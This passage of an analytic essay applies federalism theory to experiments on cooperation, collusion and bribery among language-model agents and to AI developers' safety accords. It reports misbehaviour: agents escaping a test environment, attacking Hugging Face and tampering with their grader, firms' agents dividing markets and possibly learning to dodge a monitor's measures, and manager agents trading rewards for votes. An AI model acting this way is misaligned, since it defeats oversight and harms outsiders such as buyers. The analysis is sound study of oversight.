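| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on how each of them acts | 0.801 |

In theory, all four kinds of arrangement can sustain full cooperation. But everyone cheating is also a stable outcome under each, so a good score depends on whether the agents find the cooperative outcome and trust one another to stick to it.

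In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests why some arrangements worked better than others. A contract states how the payoffs have changed, whereas an agent that sees only a record of past moves has to work out what they mean. Agents with a long record did worse than those with a short one. Strangely, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. The agents also had no way to agree on which moves should count against a partner. A charter that serves as a focal point fills this kind of gap. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to the versions tested, and that a reputation system with agreed norms might do better.

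In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated about as much when the chance of another round was 70 per cent as when it was 90. This is a weak test of the theory that cooperation rests on patience, because both chances are high enough to sustain cooperation. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points a round and mutual cheating earned 1, while a player that cheated a cooperator got 3. With those payoffs, the threat to stop cooperating forever after one act of cheating is enough to deter it whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. A better test would use chances below 50 per cent, which would cover cases such as an agent that will probably not last the month.

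### Handing over a decision

Mediation comes closest to what a firm does when it cedes authority to a charter. A mediator is a third party that players can let decide for them, and how it acts depends on who else has delegated to it. Each agent proposed a plan for a mediator, then voted for the plans it approved of. The experimenters put the most popular plan into effect, and every agent could read it before choosing whether to delegate or play for itself.

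A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to cheat on behalf of a player that delegates alone. The table shows what a player earns under this plan.

| The player's choice | If the other delegates | If the other cheats | If the other cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under a good plan, delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than cheating when the other player delegates too. The agents usually proposed plans that came close to this standard. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma and trust game, both players could safely delegate under 80 to 89 per cent of the proposals. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the public goods game and one other game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not delegate when they should have. GPT-4o sometimes worked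 out that one choice was best and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

An agent that delegates to the mediator gives up the final say over its move, even without an outside threat. But it gives up very little, because the mediator decides only one move, under a plan that everyone has read, and the agent can refuse next time. The experimenters also offered the mediator, so the agents never chose whether to have one.

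The approach gets harder with more members. Suppose the twelve firms used a mediator to pay for fraud checks. If the mediator pays the fees only when all twelve firms delegate, every firm has a reason to delegate, because a firm that stays out gets no fraud checks. But one faulty agent that refuses to delegate, perhaps because it prefers to stay unpredictable, would shut down the service. If the plan tolerates one absentee, each firm will want to be the one that stays out and saves its fee.

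Contracts avoid this by making cheating unprofitable even for a single player. If a player that cheats a cooperator has to hand over 2 of its points to the cooperator, the cheater ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The fine works because software collects it every time.

Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too nice to its partners. An owner whose agent accepts any reasonable-looking contract could find that the charter works well but mostly benefits other people.

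### When successful agents spread

Owners will replace agents that earn too little, so Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if owners kept switching to the models that scored best. They started with equal numbers of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, a model became more common if it earned more than average against the current mix, and rarer if it earned less.

With no arrangement to support cooperation, the switching drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. The average rose to 0.992 with repetition, 0.999 with contracts and 1.000 with mediation. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't make the calculation for the reputation games because partners changed constantly. With these arrangements, the models that became less common were those that cheated or failed to delegate when cooperating would have benefited them.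 Under mediation, GPT-4o scored only 0.24 against the original mix, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85. Once the poor performers had gone, the remaining models cooperated with one another almost all the time.

Owners who want their agents to earn more can wreck a federation or strengthen it, depending on whether cheating earns more. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users with no enforcement. Each user chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited, and the model then wrote a program to play the game. Users tended to copy the choices of others who had earned more. In groups of four, the population ended up with between 57 and 91 per cent of the possible range of welfare, depending on the game. In groups of 64, it ended up with between 4 and 23 per cent, and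 at least four in five users had chosen selfish instructions.

These games lasted 20 rounds, so repetition alone did not keep the larger groups cooperating. Each program could see how many players had cooperated in the last round but not which ones. In the public goods game, a player got back half of what it contributed in a group of four and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. De Figueiredo and Weingast's model predicts this collapse in large groups. Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition worked well, but their games had only two or three players, who knew exactly who had done what.

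The good results under contracts and mediation also need caution. The calculation selected from six existing models, none of them built to exploit a badly written contract, and in a real market somebody would build a model to do that.

### A written ban compared with a fine

In *CoopEval*, the agents' agreements took effect automatically, so the results can't separate the effect of the words from that of enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They put language models in charge of two firms that sold the same two goods over many rounds. Each firm chose how much of each good to supply, and a good's price fell as its total supply rose. The firms could see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes, but could not talk to each other.

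To simplify, suppose each unit costs 40 to make and a good's price is 100 minus half the number of units supplied. If the firms compete, each supplies 40 units of each good, the price is 60, and each firm earns 1,600 a round. If each firm instead keeps to one good and leaves the other to its rival, each supplies 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. Economists call this market division, a form of collusion, and here the firms could do it without communicating.

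Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, separate software monitored public market data for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profits, and as a last resort suspended a firm from the market. A firm that changed its behaviour could earn credits to reduce its fines. Six pairings of models each played 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

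| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

On average the ban made almost no difference, but its effects varied by model. Two firms running on Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban (the average fell from 3.20 to 2.40), while two running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more (the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60). Sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings.

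The agents had read about the sanctions but still kept drifting into collusion. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs. A single threat that was never carried out might have been much less effective.

Part of the improvement may come from reminders, because the software also told the firms every round how they stood and how to recover. Running the same reminders without fines would settle that. The software looked for collusion by measuring how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored the results with the same two measures. Firms could therefore have learned to avoid the patterns that brought fines and still kept prices high. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines account for some of that, so the figures don't show how much buyers gained.

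The failure of the ban is weaker evidence against written charters than it looks. In Weingast's model, a written limit works because the people whom a breach would hurt can recognise it and resist together. In this market a breach hurt the buyers, who weren't players, while both firms profited, so neither had a reason to hold the other to the rule. A fairer test would use the game in which a leader can wrong one of two responders, and see whether the responders resist together more often when they have a written statement of what counts as a wrong. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do show that agents won't reliably keep a rule when everyone with any power gains by breaking it, as Filippov and colleagues would have predicted of constitutions.

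### When the enforcer is an agent

Software that follows fixed rules can't take a bribe or run for re-election. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave the enforcer's job to a language model instead. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, again with 20 tokens each per round. One agent was the manager, and only it could see what each worker had contributed. It could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from a worker, and each spent on rewards gave a worker 3. In most versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds and could send private messages.

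Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 cooperated 16 per cent of the time by itself and 100 per cent of the time under a manager. Most of the gain may come from conversation rather than from the manager, because the groups with managers could also talk. In another of their experiments, talk without a manager raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 per cent. Qwen Plus reached 62 per cent with talk alone and between 56 and 76 per cent with a manager.

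The results also varied a lot between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment without talk or a manager, and 55.5 per cent of the time in another with the same conditions. Each setup had at most five trials, and "cooperation" meant contributing anything above zero, so small differences in these figures mean little.

Mixed groups give better evidence of a manager's effect, because they could talk whether or not they had one. With an elected manager, groups drawn from five different models cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Without one, groups that included Qwen cooperated 9 to 19.5 percentage points less. When an unmanaged group included both Qwen and Grok, its contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager, but unmanaged groups seem to have been unable to do the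 same with two likely free-riders.

Seyedin and colleagues also studied how managers and would-be managers behaved. They gave some managers a salary of 5 tokens a round and counted how often agents privately offered a deal, typically a reward in return for a vote.

| Model | Offers without a salary | Offers with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
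| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The table gives the number of offers per 100 turns that an agent played. Seyedin and colleagues say in their summary that the salary makes every model except GPT-4o start making deals, but Claude and Qwen made deals without it. For the other three, the salary seems to have made the job worth buying. A manager earns 25 extra tokens over a five-round term. A candidate could buy two votes for 3 tokens each, leaving each voter with 9. With its own vote, it would have a majority of five and still be 19 tokens ahead.

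It is less clear whether this is corruption. The manager pays for rewards from its own earnings, and each token it spends adds 3 to somebody else's, so a bribe makes the whole group richer. Groups run by Claude, which made plenty of deals, earned more than almost any others. But the two sides honoured only 18 per cent of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end. The danger is that an agent wins the office by offering the best deals rather than by managing well.

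Secrecy had smaller effects. When a punished agent couldn't see who had punished it or why, Claude broke 2.0 per cent of its public promises to contribute, GPT-4o broke 2.4 per cent and Grok broke 4.3 per cent. None of the three broke any when everyone could see the punishments. Qwen broke about 21 per cent either way. These figures don't show whether managers punish more unfairly in secret, which matters more to a federation because members can unite against a false charge only if they can recognise one.

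The voters rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48. Nearly all members were contributing, so they had little reason to want a change, and the low turnover doesn't prove that the elections failed. But some members did vote against the manager, and their votes were split among the challengers. A bad manager might have survived in the same way.

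### How little these experiments test overreach

Of the two dilemmas of federalism, most of these experiments test only free-riding, because the enforcer can't misbehave.

| Experiment | Who enforces | Could the enforcer cheat the members? |
|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | The members punish one another | There is no centre |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Software carries out the plan or contract | No |
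| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Software applies fixed penalties | No |
| Seyedin and colleagues | An agent acts as manager | It can punish unfairly, but can't keep what it takes |

Even the manager has little to gain from abusing its power, because the tokens it takes from workers disappear. If it kept them, it could spend its 10 punishment tokens on innocent workers and take 30 from them, for a net gain of 20 every round, four times its salary. The workers also couldn't leave, although the threat of leaving is the main thing that keeps a centre honest in the repeated-game model. An experiment that let the manager keep the fines and let the workers leave would show whether agents use that threat, and whether they use it when the manager cheats only some of them.

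That experiment would also make the results for contracts easier to interpret. All the players usually accepted the contract that won the vote. They may have judged correctly that software wouldn't cheat them, or they might just as readily accept an enforcer that could cheat them.

### Enforcement in the service of a cartel

Cooperation among some agents can be collusion against everyone else. In the simplified market above, dividing the goods between the two firms raises their combined profits by 400 a round and costs their buyers 1,400, through higher prices and purchases they no longer make. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their own results could help agents collude in this way.

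Cartels also have a free-riding problem. A firm that secretly supplies 30 units of its rival's good earns an extra 450 that round, but if the rival then goes back to competing, the cheating firm loses 200 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.75, those losses are worth 600 today, which is more than the 450 gain, so the cartel holds. It collapses at 0.6, where they are worth only 300. Buyers are therefore safer when sellers use short-lived agents that put little weight on future profits.

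A contract removes that protection. If the two firms agree that whoever sells the other's good must pay 500, cheating becomes unprofitable, however impatient the agents are. This is the arrangement that scored best in *CoopEval*, and it would work here for the same reason. Agents don't always need a contract to collude, since half the market experiment's runs without rules ended in severe collusion. But a contract would make such a cartel last longer and might extend it to more firms.

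The same could happen with the twelve purchasing agents. Their service can bar suppliers and fine members, and it may see all their orders. It could use those powers to fine any firm that pays more than an agreed price for freight, which would save the twelve money while honest hauliers lost it. The charter's rules might look much the same to the members, who might all be happy with them.

The sanctions in the market experiment worked against the firms because the firms had no vote on the rules. Two sellers writing their own charter would have no reason to ban dividing the market. Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each arrangement, listing what it does and the safety failures found in tests. That might help regulators notice a cartel, although a cartel is unlikely to publish one. Letting suppliers join the federation alongside the twelve firms could also help,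 because some members would then have a reason to defend a rule against price fixing. Even then, the firms and suppliers could agree to pass the cost on to the public, who would not be members.

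## What AI developers have pooled so far, and why

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, describes this as the first confirmed case of a leading AI developer losing control of one of its own models during testing.

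The companies that train such models then had to decide whether a shared danger justified shared rules, with money at stake. Riker's 1975 wording covers internal threats, and this one came from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. A disaster of that size would hurt every developer, whoever caused it, so each gains from the others' precautions and is tempted to avoid the expense of its own. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, that temptation makes an alliance unreliable and a federation worth having.

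### From a letter to a White House accord

Employees of AI companies put their case in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter gives nobody the right to inspect a company, and its signatories can withhold only their own work, though that may still give them some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Researchers can change employers easily, so developers may compete for them much as provinces compete for firms. However, Amodei's claim about recruits benefits his own company.

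Amodei's September essay called for "pacing", which meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development. He wanted each leading developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

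Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Nobody gave a figure for what pace would be too fast.

Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Two other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity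 nonprofit SecureBio, have less access, and SecureBio needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations for what *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive their developers. It is sending six people for four months to look for models trying to subvert their own safeguards, under what its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits on its work, so outsiders can at least learn what the team couldn't see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), praises the choice of partners but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI tied the pilot to the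 weaker White House accord and didn't mention the promise.

President Trump and one executive each from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed that accord on 29 September. It committed the companies to four layers of control: monitoring of their own models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign, and that the accord has no legal force.

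| Step | Who can check | Who can punish | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody new | Signatories, by resigning | Any signatory |
| Anthropic's evaluators | METR, and others with less access | Nobody, though METR can publish criticism | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four organisations, within agreed limits | Nobody, though some can publish criticism | OpenAI, when the pilots end |
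| White House accord | An auditor that each company chooses | Nobody under the accord | Any signatory |

Publication can hurt a company through its customers, recruits and investors, so the third column understates the pressure somewhat. But no one listed in the table can fine a developer, order it to stop training a model or stop it from leaving.

### An alliance with a host

By the definitions of federal theory, the accord is an alliance, although Trump called it "almost like a constitution". The companies agreed to act alike but created no authority over themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor or testing method. Internal teams and auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, so if an auditor finds that one company's models have been breaking into other people's computers, the other five signatories gain no right to act.

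The White House acts more like a host than a central authority. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set some dates. Each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee review its compliance.

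The minimum standards are internal, so a practice that breaks the rules of one of the six companies may be acceptable under another's. Outsiders will then struggle to agree on what counts as a breach, which is the kind of agreement Weingast's focal points make possible. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. If they produce one, it could partly serve as a charter even without a court to enforce it. The accord already contains one fairly clear rule, that models should not gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.

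The Hugging Face breach was probably only part of the reason for this cooperation. Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for acting, alongside the growing use of AI to build better AI, and his essay appeared two months after it. But OpenAI had proposed federal rules on 2 June, before the breach, and noted then that developers had already adopted earlier White House commitments. There were other motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. The breach probably made the companies readier to admit inspectors, but it did not lead them to set up a common authority, so it fits Niou and Ordeshook's account better than Riker's.

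### Who owns the language that agents speak

Developers had already given up control of two protocols for connecting AI agents, without any emergency. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a set of rules that lets an agent connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. Google gave its protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software, in June 2025. That December Anthropic gave its own to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business backed the fund from the start. All this happened at least seven months before the breach at Hugging Face.

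The factory problem from Weingast's theory explains why a company would give away something so useful. Suppose Google builds hundreds of products around a protocol that Anthropic owns. Anthropic could then change the rules to suit its own models, and Google would have to follow or rebuild. If Google foresees this, it will stay away, and Anthropic will own a protocol that few others use. An open licence offers some protection, because it lets anyone copy the protocol and develop their own version, which programmers call forking. Transferring the protocol to a neutral owner offers more protection, because Anthropic can no longer decide on the official version alone.

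The Linux Foundation's template charter divides authority over a project between the foundation and a technical steering committee. The committee runs the project and tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, each member has one vote. Amending the charter takes two thirds of the committee and the foundation's approval. The foundation also holds the project's trademarks, so a founder that falls out with the committee can't take the name with it. When IBM joined Agent2Agent in 2025, that project's committee had seats for eight companies, including Google.

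Anthropic gave up rather less influence. The new fund's board controls the budget and decides which projects to admit, but each project sets its own technical direction. The engineers who had led the Model Context Protocol, several of them from Anthropic, continued to lead it. Ownership changed immediately, but control over the protocol's content will change only as people from other companies take over the work.

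Leaving is legal and nearly free, but rarely attractive. Suppose a company's customers use the protocol to reach 1,000 services, each worth $10 a year to them. If the company starts a rival version that makes each connection worth $12, but only 100 services adopt it, its customers get $1,200 a year instead of $10,000. The rival is worth more to them only once 834 services have adopted it. The foundation doesn't gain what the customers lose, so in de Figueiredo and Weingast's terms, this exit cost holds members in without giving the centre a reason to exploit them.

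These foundations come closer to federations than anything the developers have agreed about safety, though their scope is very narrow. The foundation and its committees have the final say on the text of a protocol, and the companies decide everything else. The arrangement supports Weingast's idea that members will accept a centre that keeps a market open and leaves them to run their own affairs. It doesn't test the harder part of his theory, in which the centre stops members from closing their markets to one another. A company can support the protocol and still refuse to let rivals' agents shop on its website, and the foundation can't stop it. A shared protocol also needs little policing, since a company that departs from it mostly harms itself.

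### A pause that does not pay for one company alone

Safety commitments are different, because a company that quietly breaks one may gain an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it revised its policy, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

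A company with a year's lead can stop for three months and still be nine months ahead, but one with a month's lead would end up two months behind. If its competitors are less careful, the world may then be no safer. So the new condition makes sense for a company deciding alone. But if every developer adopted the same rule, nobody would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

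Some invented payoffs show what is missing. Two developers choose each year whether to pace their work or race.

| What a developer gains in a year | If its rival paces | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 8 | 1 |
| It races | 10 | 5 |

A developer that has promised to pace whatever its rival does will earn 1 a year, because the rival does better by racing. The February revision amounts to withdrawing such a promise. Each company could instead pace as long as the other does, and race permanently after a breach. Racing in secret would then gain 2 in the first year and lose 3 in every later one. At a discount factor of 0.75, the later losses are worth 9 today, so both keep pacing if each can reliably see what the other is doing. If a breach has only a 20 per cent chance of being detected, the expected loss is 1.8, which is less than the gain of 2, so each does better by racing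 in secret.

This is the best argument for embedded evaluators. They make it more likely that someone will notice a breach, though they can't punish anyone, and Amodei calls them the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. The scope of their access matters a good deal for this purpose. METR has broad access at Anthropic, while OpenAI's assessors work on agreed topics. An assessor who may examine only one training run can confirm that it is going slowly, but not that the company has no other run under way.

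Better detection may not be enough if AI speeds up its own development, as Amodei says it has begun to do, because a short lead could then grow into a long one. If racing alone were worth 20 in the first year instead of 10, a developer that broke the agreement would gain 12 and lose only 9 later, so each would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. Only a penalty larger than the value of future cooperation would deter it, and imposing one requires a central authority.

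Developers do sometimes stop on their own. After the breach, OpenAI paused some training and slowed its wider work, according to Holland & Knight. But it was responding to the conduct of its own agents, and further trouble would have harmed it more than anyone else. California has since sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company will take precautions when it expects to bear the damage itself, but Riker's bargain is supposed to cover dangers that fall on everyone.

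### Who pays the inspectors

An inspector needs a reason to be honest, just as the centre does in the repeated-game model. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to keep a large contract has some reason to go easy on its client.

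METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties show how few people work in the field and how hard it will be to find inspectors with no connection to anyone in it, though they don't show bias in any of METR's findings. More than 100 researchers signed a public letter in September asking that evaluators not be owned by the companies, do other significant business with them or take payment that depends on their findings.

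Anthropic says that in the long run the money for safety evaluation should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If all the developers paid into a pooled fund and none could withdraw its share after a bad report, the industry would have a common treasury and an inspector that answered to the members together, which is more than Congress had under the Articles of Confederation. The companies would also need rules for who appoints the inspector and what happens to a company that stops paying.

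### What competition law forbids

If the developers did agree to limit the pace of progress and to fine anyone who broke the limit, American courts might treat the agreement as illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as such a restriction. Companies that punish a violator by jointly refusing to deal with it may also be running an unlawful boycott.

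The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, gives joint research ventures some protection from US antitrust law. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and ventures that register are not liable for triple damages. Congress later extended some of that protection to organisations that develop standards. The law firm Holland & Knight considers pacing agreements only partly protected, and advises companies to involve the government and perhaps seek a new exemption.

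The law allows some kinds of pooling much more readily than others. Companies can share a protocol, develop a safety standard or let in an inspector without promising to produce less. They take a much greater legal risk if they agree on penalties or on limits to how fast they develop AI. This matches what they have done so far, although they might have avoided penalties anyway, since few companies would agree to be fined.

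Legal suspicion of such agreements also has a good basis. In the market experiment of *Institutional AI*, the firms that cooperated best did so at their buyers' expense. A limit on new models would let the developers with the best current ones sell them for longer without a challenger, and the critic in *The American Conservative* expects costly rules to keep new companies out altogether. Amodei's defenders can answer that a safety limit, unlike a cartel, protects people outside the industry, but the same agreement could both protect and exploit them. An inspector with no stake in the industry could help distinguish the two effects, for instance by checking whether a limit binds the leading companies or only those behind them.

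### The case for compulsion

Many people therefore expect the government to supply the centre. It can impose penalties without breaking competition law, and it can bind companies that would never have signed an agreement. Amodei writes that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His November essay proposes legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for a federal role because only the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in defence against chemical and biological weapons. The only body that has tried to punish a developer for the July breach is California's state government.

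On this view, the pledges of 2026 are a stopgap, and we can learn little about AI developers from the theory of federal bargains, because developers are not sovereign. A legislature can order them to admit inspectors, as it orders banks, without offering anything in return.

The government had not done so by early December 2026, however, and it may not want to. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The officials who would write the rules would also need to know what to compel, and they depend on the developers for most of what they know about the newest models, which gives the developers bargaining power. In Ziblatt's account of Germany, Prussia left capable governments in place because it needed them to do the work. A regulator will probably do the same with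 companies' own safety teams, which the accord already relies on.

The companies are also helping to write the rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that OpenAI's blueprint would build a national framework out of existing and pending state laws, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". In August the White House invited the largest developers to a meeting about rules for advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government was keeping those rules private and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. If a few large companies settle the terms and the state then applies them to everyone, the centre will be legally enforcing a bargain among its strongest members. In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, members with the least power to leave get the worst terms, and a small laboratory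 can't escape American law.

This reply suggests that what the developers agree on among themselves now will shape what a government later enforces, much as the twelve firms' choice of charter would shape what their service could do to them. A bargain still needs the state, because someone has to punish anyone who breaks it, and neither the companies nor their evaluators can.

No government can compel countries to cooperate with each other. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety, and the two countries have taken a first step by setting up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither can inspect the other's laboratories or fine it, and each has reason to fear that the other will race in secret. Like the states that Riker, Niou and Ordeshook wrote about, each can refuse to cooperate, and so far they have not formed even an alliance.
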